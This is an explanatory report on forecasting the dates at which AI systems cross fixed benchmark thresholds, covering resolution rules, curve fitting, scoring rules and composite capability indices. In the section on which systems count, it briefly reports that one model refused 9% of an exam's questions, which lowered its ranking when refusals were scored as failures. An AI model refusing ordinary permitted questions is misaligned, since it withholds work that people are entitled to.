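# Forecasting when AI systems will cross fixed evaluation thresholds

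## What does it mean to forecast the date of a threshold crossing?

A threshold forecast is a prediction of the date by which some AI system will reach a given score on a given test, or of the probability that one will do so by each of many dates. For example, one might forecast that an AI system will score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2028. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score any system has achieved by a given date. A threshold crossing is the first date on which a qualifying system has a qualifying score at or above the stated level.

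Forecasting platforms collect such forecasts from the public, researchers derive them from trends in past scores, and planners use them to decide when to act. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to tie contingency plans to observable triggers, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. They argue that plans that assume slow progress need revision once this happens. Several AI companies also promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, and they can use a forecast of when that will happen to judge how long they have to prepare.

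### Fixing the target

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions by subject experts in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. According to Scale AI, which made the test with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), 14% of the questions require reading a diagram or figure. The date when AI systems reach 90% on the test is undefined until someone specifies the version of the test, the scoring, the tools and computing power allowed, the systems that count, the source of the score and the deadline. These written conditions make up the resolution rule, which determines whether and when a forecast came true.

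A forecast of a threshold crossing has to specify the version of the test. For its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, the testing company Artificial Analysis leaves out the questions with images and runs the other 2,158. By October 2026 its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, listed the exam among its legacy evaluations, and its main index now includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, instead. Ninety per cent is a different target on the full exam, on the text-only part and on HLE-Diamond.

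Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt per question and has another language model check the answer. Other scoring rules can produce very different results. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, and 85.8% on average when all four attempts had to succeed. The best model reached 92.4% under that last rule, so models have already crossed a 95% threshold on this test if they are scored on a single attempt, but not if all four must succeed.

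Tools matter about as much. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56.8% on the exam of that name without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. Because a model with a search engine could find the answers online, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and marked answers wrong where the model had evidently looked them up. The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter far more. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that, on the same day, scored 62.7% on a reasoning test with a neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own.

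More computing power does not always produce a higher score. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that the model scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode at $14.19 per task, but 45.7% at its maximum effort setting, which cost $44.70 per task. A resolution rule therefore has to name a setting or accept the best result from any of them.

It has also become harder to decide which systems count. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Across several tests, it ranked at or near the top when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the prompts it refused, and markedly lower when testers counted refusals as failures. A resolution rule should state beforehand whether a pair of models counts as one system and whether an unreleased model qualifies.

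The date of a crossing also depends on whose scores are used. The aggregator LLM Stats listed a top score of 64.7% on *Humanity's Last Exam* in mid-May 2026, while the best result in Artificial Analysis' own testing was still 55.5% in August. By then, a 60% threshold had been crossed according to LLM Stats but not Artificial Analysis.

A carefully written rule deliberately includes tedious detail. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) will use the score in a named column of the CAIS dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on that day. A companion question, Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), also breaks ties in favour of the model that reached the high score first.

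Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, condenses all this into an equation, which in simplified form reads

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the reported score, θ the model's ability, p the prompting or agent set-up, r the computing budget, j the judge and ε random error. The function h depends on the benchmark and its version. Forecasters usually care about the trend in θ but see only Y, which can also rise when someone changes p, r or j.

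Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms need verifiable criteria, which narrow a broad idea such as human-level AI. They expect platforms to give earlier dates than surveys with wider definitions, because a narrower target is easier to reach.

### Score forecasts and date forecasts

Good Judgment Open asks forecasters to predict AI's score on Humanity's Last Exam at a fixed date, while Mantic, in *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score*, asks when AI will reach a fixed score on the same exam. A question in either form can be converted into the other.

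Picture a graph with time along the bottom and the frontier score up the side. Draw many possible futures on it as lines that start at today's score and rise or stay level. They never fall, because a record stands until a better system replaces it. Now draw a vertical line at some date D. The heights at which the futures meet it make up a forecast of the score at D. A horizontal line at some score S meets the futures at various dates, and those make up a forecast of the crossing date. Look at the point where the vertical and horizontal lines meet. Any future that passes through or above this point has reached S by date D, and any future that passes below it has not. Hence

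P(crossing date of S is D or earlier) = P(frontier score at D is S or higher)

A forecast of the best score by a fixed date also gives the chance of crossing a threshold by that date, which is one point on a forecast of the crossing date. In February 2026 the crowd on Good Judgment Open gave a 34% chance that the best score by 18 December would be from 50% up to 55%, a 45% chance that it would be from 55% to 65%, and a 21% chance that it would be from 65% to 75%. Adding the top two bands gives a 66% chance that some model reaches 55% by then, and the top band alone gives a 21% chance that one reaches 65%. An upper quartile also gives such a point. In Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), fourteen forecasters put the upper quartile for the best score before 2026 at 75.1%, which means a one-in-four chance of crossing that score by then.

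A full date forecast requires the same calculation for a series of dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the frontier score will be at least 90% by the end of 2027, 55% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2029. The chance of a crossing during 2028 is 25%. If that probability is spread evenly over the year, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in October 2028, the median date.

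Uncertainty about scores creates more uncertainty about dates when scores rise more slowly. If scores rise by 20 points a year, an error of 5 points moves the forecast date by three months. If progress slows to 4 points a year, the same error moves it by fifteen months.

The conversion requires that both questions use the same resolution rule and that the score is a running record. If a leaderboard's owners regrade or remove a result, the top score can fall, and a system that crossed S may be below it on date D. People may also answer the two forms of the question inconsistently. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a survey in which AI experts considered 32 milestones in both forms. They named the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and also gave its chance of being reached by 2026 and by 2036. In principle the answers lie on one curve, but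 Sarma and colleagues report that a change of framing can shift expert estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

### Long tails, "never" and jumps

A forecast is a probability distribution over dates, and a single date only summarizes it. Metaculus forecasters have put the median for the first "weakly general" AI system at 23 June 2028, with a range from 11 November 2026 to March 2032. The late side of that range is more than twice as long as the early side. This is common, because a crossing can be delayed indefinitely but cannot come earlier than tomorrow.

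The probabilities over all dates can add up to less than 100%, with the rest assigned to "never on this test". Every test has a ceiling, the highest score it allows in practice, which is often below 100% because some items are faulty. If the ceiling of Humanity's Last Exam were 88%, no system would score 90%, however able. Testers may also move to a newer version before anyone reports the score. Suppose the forecaster above assigns 20% to "never". The median of October 2028 takes that 20% into account, while the median among only the futures in which a crossing happens is late May 2028. Forecasters who publish a date should say which median it is.

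The smooth curve in many forecasts also hides that the frontier score rises in steps, staying flat until somebody releases a better model. At the start of April 2026, the top score on LLM Stats was 53.1%. Claude Mythos Preview then raised it to 64.7%, so thresholds of 54%, 60% and 64% all have the same crossing date there. A forecaster with an excellent estimate of the trend can still miss the date by months, because it depends on one company's release schedule.

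### Kinds of target

Humanity's Last Exam is scored from 0% to 100%. Such scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Forecasters often straighten the curve with the logit, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. On the logit scale, the step from 10% to 50% is the same size as the step from 50% to 90%, and another step of that size reaches only about 98.8%.

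An index has no such upper bound. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains why an index is needed. A single test covers a limited range of difficulty, so GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath. An index estimates one scale from many benchmarks together, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The choice of benchmarks is therefore part of what is being forecast. Anthropic computes its own version from a different selection and warns that its figures are not directly comparable with the public ones (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

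Task length is measured in human working time. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that evaluators estimate an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A threshold such as one working week is easier to picture than an index value.

A joint threshold is reached only when several criteria are all met, such as a 90% exam score and a one-week time horizon. Its date cannot be earlier than the date on which the last criterion is met.

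### Judging a forecast

If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen, that alone does not prove the forecast was bad, so forecasts have to be judged in groups. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For dates, calibration means that about half of the thresholds are crossed before their forecast median dates, with those never crossed counted as late.

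Calibration alone is a low bar, because a forecaster can meet it by repeating the average rate for every question. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all questions. For a forecast of 80% that a system will cross a threshold by a certain day:

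- The system crosses in time: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The system does not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A lower Brier score is better. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events an 80% chance and 80 of them happen, the average score is 0.16. It would have been 0.20 if the forecaster had claimed certainty every time, and 0.25 with 50% every time. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, cites this property in describing the Brier score as a proper scoring rule. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published averages on a set of real-world questions: 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Random guesses would average about 0.333. These scores are comparable only on similar questions, since easy questions lower everyone's score.

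Threshold forecasts make it particularly hard to judge a forecaster's accuracy. When one release moves the frontier past five thresholds in a day, five forecasts come true together but provide roughly one piece of evidence about the forecaster. Long-range forecasts also take years to resolve. Sarma and colleagues say forecasting platforms are well calibrated on well-specified short-term questions, but caution that this does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

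A backtest checks a forecasting method on past data it was not fitted to, which can partly substitute for waiting to see whether its forecasts come true. For example, a forecaster might fit a trend to scores up to the end of 2024, forecast the crossings of 2025 and compare the forecasts with the actual dates. Costa asks forecasters to freeze the protocol in advance. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the method until it reproduces dates they already know.

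## How is one benchmark's score turned into a date?

A forecaster plots the benchmark's past frontier scores against time, fits a curve to them and reads off the date at which the curve reaches the threshold. Curves that closely match over the past data can still reach a threshold such as 90% years apart, because they differ mainly near the ceiling.

### Lines, logistic curves and Gompertz curves

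The simplest choice is a straight line, which adds the same number of points every month. It has no ceiling, so it eventually predicts scores above 100%.

A logistic curve levels off. It follows from the assumption that the score s grows in proportion both to its current size and to the share of the ceiling L that remains:

ds/dt = k · s · (1 − s/L)

The constant k sets the speed. Rearranging and integrating gives

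ln(s/(L − s)) = k(t − t0)

where t0 is the midpoint, the date at which the score is half of L. The left-hand side is the logit again, with the score taken as a fraction of the ceiling. Solving for the score gives the S-shaped curve

score(t) = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

and solving for time gives the crossing date t* of a threshold S:

t* = t0 + (1/k) · ln(S/(L − S))

As S gets closer to L, the logarithm grows without limit and the crossing date moves later. If S equals or exceeds L, there is no crossing date.

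A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint. Its slope is still 75% of the maximum at a quarter and at three quarters of the ceiling, which is why a straight line often fits the middle of a benchmark's history well. At 90% of the ceiling the slope has dropped to 36% of the maximum, so a line fitted to the middle years gives too early a date for a high threshold.

A Gompertz curve, score(t) = L · exp(−exp(−k(t − t0))), is also S-shaped but asymmetric. It is steepest at about 37% of the ceiling L, and it approaches the ceiling more slowly than it rises from zero. It crosses the threshold S at t0 − (1/k) · ln(ln(L/S)), which is usually later than the crossing date from a logistic curve fitted to the same data with the same ceiling.

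Both S-curves need a value for L, and early scores say very little about it. While the score is far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is almost a plain exponential:

score(t) ≈ L · exp(−k·t0) · exp(kt)

Here the ceiling L and the midpoint t0 appear only as part of a single constant, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits early data about as well as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. For example, two tests might have ceilings of 60% and 100%, with scores on both initially doubling about every six months. Scores at the start, after six months and after a year might be 4.6%, 8.6% and 15.0% on the first test, and 4.8%, 9.1% and 16.7% on the second. An error of a point or two in each score would hide the difference. After three years the scores would be 51% and 76%. The forecaster cannot estimate the ceiling from the data until growth has visibly slowed.

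### A worked example

When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model they tested scored 8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A straight line through the two scores, which are 22 months apart, rises 3.0 points a month. At that rate, reaching 90% would take another 15.8 points and about 5 more months, which gives a date of April 2027.

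A logistic curve has three unknowns (L, k and t0), and two points can fix only two of them, so the forecaster has to assume a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%:

- January 2025: ln(8/92) = −2.44
- November 2026: ln(74.2/25.8) = 1.06
- Speed: k = (1.06 + 2.44)/22 = 0.159 per month
- Threshold: ln(90/10) = 2.20
- Remaining time: (2.20 − 1.06)/0.159 = about 7 months

The same calculation with other ceilings, and with a Gompertz curve, gives the following waits from November 2026, in months.

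| Assumed ceiling | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 11 |
| 95% | 10 | 15 |
| 92% | 14 | 21 |
| 91% | 17 | 26 |
| 90% or lower | never | never |

The same two scores thus support any date from April 2027 to January 2029, or no date. The ceiling makes most of the difference.

The two scores are also not strictly comparable, because Fable 5.2 had tools and the models of January 2025 did not. In an R&D World (2026) table compiled from the companies' own documents, tools raised four models' scores on the exam by between 5.5 points (Claude Mythos 5) and 10.8 points (OpenAI's GPT-5.5). Some of the rise from 8% to 74.2% therefore came from adding tools, so the fitted trend is too steep.

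Extrapolating separately from scores without tools and scores with tools gives rather different dates. Without tools, the score rose from 8% to 59.0%, which Mythos 5 reached in June 2026. A logistic curve through those points with a ceiling of 100% reaches 90% in May 2027. With tools, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 64.7% by 7 April 2026, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The score with tools then rose only 9.5 points in the seven months to November. A straight line through the two scores with tools reaches 90% in November 2027. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100%, 95% and 92% reach that threshold 18, 22 and 30 months after November 2026, so the latest date is May 2029.

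The second pair is the right kind of data for a target that allows tools, but two releases seven months apart are weak evidence of a trend. The choice of starting point moves the date about as much as the choice of ceiling. A reasonable forecast would spread the probability from spring 2027 well into 2028, with some left for later dates and for "never".

### Which curve fits past benchmarks?

More data points can in principle settle the choice of curve. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the frontier scores of models released from 2019 to 2025 on five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

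Krakauer chose between the curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a number that rewards a close fit and penalizes every extra parameter. Lower is better. The penalty matters here, since the S-curves have four parameters and a line has two. (The fourth is normally a floor, useful for a test such as MMLU on which guessing alone earns 25%.)

| Benchmark | Points | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Best fit |
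|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic, ceiling 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic, ceiling 92% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz, ceiling 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line |

Most of these comparisons are nearly tied. AIC values are commonly read by taking exp(difference/2) as the relative support for the better model. On MMLU, the logistic curve has only 1.1 times the support of the Gompertz curve and 1.7 times that of the line. The clearest result is on GPQA Diamond, where the logistic curve has about 630 times the support of the line. Even there, the data cannot distinguish the logistic curve from the Gompertz curve, and the worked example shows that the two can give dates months apart.

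HumanEval's fitted ceiling of 104% is impossible, since nobody can solve more than all of the tasks. Krakauer takes it to mean that the scores had not yet levelled off. A straight line was the preferred fit for MATH for a similar reason. Scores cannot rise in a line for ever, but the nine points showed too little sign of a bend to justify two more parameters. The ceilings of 92% and 94% also call for caution, because each comes from seven or eight points. Taken literally, the 92% ceiling means that no system will ever score 95% on GPQA Diamond, and eight points are far too few to support that claim.

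### Release date, training compute and two-step methods

All the fits so far use time as the only input. Time stands in for the things that make models better, chiefly more computing power and better algorithms, and the forecast assumes that these keep improving at the same pace. Time also predicts scores better for frontier models than for models in general, because companies keep releasing small, cheap models that are well behind the best. When Krakauer fitted a straight line to all models, release date accounted for between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores.

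An older approach predicts the score from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute, so the forecaster fits an S-curve of score against log-FLOP. The curve gives the compute needed to reach a threshold, and the forecaster must then predict when somebody will use that much. If the largest training runs double in compute every nine months, for instance, a threshold that needs ten times the compute of today's largest run is 3.3 doublings, or 30 months, away. Better algorithms would shorten the wait by reaching the same score with less compute.

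David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) was an early test of this approach. It used compute to predict results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and found that the aggregate score was predictable but scores on individual tasks were not. Companies have since stopped publishing the training compute of most frontier models, which makes the approach harder to apply.

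Two-step methods forecast a benchmark score by way of a measure of general ability. The forecaster first predicts how this measure will rise over time, then estimates the benchmark score that corresponds to each level. One such measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Another is the first principal component (PC-1) of a table of benchmark results, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Krakauer and others have found that PC-1 captures most of this variation.

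Written out, with the rating rising in a straight line and the logit of the score depending on the rating, the two steps are

rating = a + b·t

logit(score) = g + h·rating

Substituting the first line into the second gives logit(score) = (g + h·a) + h·b·t, which is a logistic curve in time with k = h·b. The two-step method therefore assumes the same shape as a direct fit. Its advantage is that it can use more data, since the first line can be fitted with ratings from before the benchmark existed and the second with scores from models that were never at the frontier.

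### Pimpale and colleagues' test of six methods

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) has the most thorough comparison of these approaches, testing six methods. Two predict the score directly, one from release date and the other from training compute. The other four use one of those two inputs to predict either Elo or PC-1, then predict the score from the result.

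Pimpale and colleagues first replaced each model's raw training compute with the smallest amount that would have produced an equally good model, according to a standard scaling law. They did this because companies often train a small model on far more data than is efficient, so that it will be cheap to run, and its raw compute then overstates its ability. In the two-step methods, they fitted the first step only to frontier models and the second to all models, assuming that ability translates into scores in the same way for frontier models and others.

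The backtest used 38 models with results on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They tested each method on every group after the oldest, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for frontier models (the root mean square error, in percentage points).

| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
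|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date with an intermediate step performed best in the backtest. If scores rise by 3 points a month, an error of 8 or 10 points still moves the predicted date by about three months. The ranking of methods is also uncertain, because few models in each group were at the frontier. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence of how well the methods work a year or more ahead, as Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge.

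For their actual forecasts, they used the Elo-based method, the runner-up, because nearly every frontier model has an Elo rating while many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. In their data, the best rating rose from 1,106 in March 2022 to 1,335 in December 2024, or about 7 points a month. If a model needed a rating of 1,440 to score 90% on some benchmark (a figure chosen for illustration), gaining the remaining 105 points at that rate would take 15 months, so the best model would reach 90% in March 2026.

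The forecasts cover three tests of AI agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real faults in software projects. Cybench consists of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench consists of research tasks in machine learning, scored so that 1 matches a human expert. Agents' scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Pimpale and colleagues gave all 17 of their models a simple set-up, with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 62.2% with the best public set-up. The researchers therefore made a "low-elicitation" forecast from their own results and a "high-elicitation" forecast that added the best scores on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench, they had results for only eight models, from the evaluation organisation METR, and made a single forecast.

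| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast score, January 2026 | Threshold | Forecast crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 90% | March 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 90% | January 2028 |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 90% | December 2026 |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | 90% | June 2027 |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1 | December 2026 |

To estimate the uncertainty in the dates, they refitted the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). The 95% intervals were October 2025 to September 2027 for SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation, April 2026 to April 2029 for Cybench, and August 2025 to May 2033 for RE-Bench. The best RE-Bench score in the data was 0.51, less than a third of the assumed ceiling of 1.67, so the upper half of that curve was almost entirely extrapolated.

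These intervals are probably too narrow on the late side. Resampling changes which models go into the fit, but Pimpale and colleagues fixed the ceiling at 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The intervals therefore don't account for the possibility that the true ceiling is lower, such as 93% or 88%.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, which put the 90% crossing in March, turned out well. The table in R&D World lists a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared on 7 April 2026, so the frontier had passed 90% by then. If only models open to general use count, the crossing came by 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which scored 95.0%. Both dates are well inside the forecast's interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too cautious because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer before they answer,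 but for this threshold it was, if anything, slightly too early.

One good result is modest evidence for the method. The interval was almost two years wide, and the companies' own scores are relevant only to the high-elicitation forecast. The low-elicitation date for the same threshold was 22 months later, so anyone who relied on it would have been badly misled. The result does settle one doubtful assumption, because a score of 95% shows that the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified is at least that high. Nobody could have inferred this from the scores of early 2025.

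### Scores near zero

Curve fitting works worst when current systems can hardly do the task. Suppose the best score on a test of 100 tasks rises from 1% to 2% in a year. A straight line then reaches 90% after another 88 years, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches it after about 9. If the system had solved one more task and scored 3%, the logistic curve would reach 90% after about 5 years. If both scores were zero, there would be no trend to extend.

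In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Erdil (2025) argues that this is a general weakness of extrapolation. He accepts that past trends are often the better guide to tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level. He thinks trends mislead for tasks the systems cannot do, because forecasters end up imagining a better version of current systems. He points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do, which mentions none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. He gives remote work and robotics as similar cases in March 2025, when a linear extrapolation might have put success decades or even centuries away.

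Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which proves that a task is possible with certain resources. By his estimates, the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and a 30-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds, so 10^24 operations of training should be enough. AI developers already have that much compute, and for most tasks they also have as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution took at most 10^45 operations to find.

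Erdil then assumes that the total compute needed to discover such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between perhaps 10^30 operations, the total developers have used so far, and 10^45. If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover 3 of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% for human-level AI by 2030 to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

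The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of an even spread over orders of magnitude, and there is little evidence for or against it. It also gives a date for human-level AI in general, so it offers only a rough idea of when a specific result, such as a 50% score on a robotics test, might become possible. But the argument's warning about trends near zero has held up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out Fable 5.2's gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test of remote work, as large and important. He also quotes Anthropic's report that the model controlled a simulated two-arm robot better than most AI systems built for the purpose. Both results came 20 months after Erdil's article.

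A finer scoring rule can sometimes show a trend while the official score is still near zero. Pimpale and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who showed that an ability that seems sudden under one measure can improve smoothly under another. If a task has ten steps and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right half the time will score about 0.1%. At 80% per step it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. A forecaster who can see the results for single steps can project step accuracy long before the official score starts to rise, then convert that projection into the official score to find the crossing date.

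## How do composite indices extend a trend beyond any one test?

A composite index combines benchmarks of different difficulty, so that harder tests still distinguish between systems when easier ones no longer do. The trend can then continue for many years, but the units of the combined scale are hard to interpret.

### The equation behind the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes each AI model with one number and each benchmark with two. The equation that connects them is

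score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b, as a fraction.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. It reverses the logit.

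A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model two units below it scores 12%.

The approach comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Dates and computing power play no part in the equation. The only input is a table of scores, and most of its cells can be empty. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind filled theirs with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the squared differences between the equation's scores and the real ones were as small as possible. (It also applied a small penalty to extreme values.)

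A toy case shows how a composite index joins two tests. Systems A and B took both tests, and system C took only the hard one.

| System | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

Give the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The rest follows from the logits of the scores, rounded to whole numbers:

- On the easy test, the logit of 50% is 0 and the logit of 88% is 2, so A has a capability of 0 and B has a capability of 2.
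- On the hard test, A's logit is −2 and B's is −1. Two units of capability raise the logit by 1, so the slope is 0.5.
- B's result on the hard test means that 0.5 · (2 − D) = −1, so the difficulty is 4.
- C's logit is 1, so 0.5 · (C − 4) = 1, and C has a capability of 6.

C never took the easy test, but it is now on the same scale as A and B, and the equation implies that it would score 99.8% on that test. A and B link the two tests because they took both. If only B had taken both, the hard test's slope would be unknown, and C could be almost anywhere above B.

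### Why two values have to be fixed

The toy case has seven unknowns (three capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes) but only five scores. Choosing the difficulty and slope of the easy test removed two unknowns, and that choice would have been necessary even with more scores. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty does not change any difference C_m − D_b, so the scores cannot determine where zero is. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 does not change any product of slope and difference, so the scores cannot determine the size of a unit either.

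The Rosetta Stone paper gives WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI uses the same equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) but instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Methodology*. If A and B in the toy case were at 130 and 150, each unit would become 10 points and C would be at 190.

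C's position depends on the other systems' results as well as its own. If B had scored 30% on the hard test instead of 27%, the test's slope and difficulty would change, and C would drop from 190 to about 182 even though its own score stayed the same. The real index has far more links between tests, so any one score matters much less. Frontier models are still the most exposed to such shifts because they are far above both fixed points.

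### The forecast to October 2028

On the paper's scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The researchers fitted a straight line to the capabilities of models that set a record when they were released. The line rises 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extended three years from the time of writing, it reaches about 4.4 units in October 2028. That three-year rise is about three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

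The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, can be used to convert the paper's scale roughly into ECI points. They are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 points, and the forecast of 4.4 corresponds to an ECI of about 192. The paper also converts the forecast to a 50% time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be 168-hour weeks, since the paper's formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, which would be 48 40-hour working weeks.

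*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls this a naive forecast because it ignores what drives the trend. Growth in computing power could slow, or AI systems could speed up AI research. The paper includes one backtest, which extends the trend as it was at the start of September 2024. The researchers chose that date as the hardest case. Every model that set a record after it was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. The forecast was slightly too low over the following year.

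### The trend in the ECI

Epoch AI has since fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, using the ECI as it stood on 1 September 2026. The line for reasoning models has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The line for the other models rose 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Each line uses only models that set a record for their kind, 13 reasoning models and 10 others.

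| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

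The anchors have no interval because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Fable 5's interval extends about 3 points either way, which is 11 weeks of progress at the current pace. Fable 5 is less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, so it is quite uncertain which of the two is more capable. A forecaster with a threshold of 162 would have dated the crossing to June rather than April, based on a difference that the data barely support.

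### From an index value back to a test score

An ECI of 174 means little on its own. To find out what it implies for a named benchmark, a forecaster puts the value into the equation together with that benchmark's difficulty and slope. The equation also works in reverse. The capability at which a model should score p is

C = D_b + (1/α_b) · ln(p/(1 − p))

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

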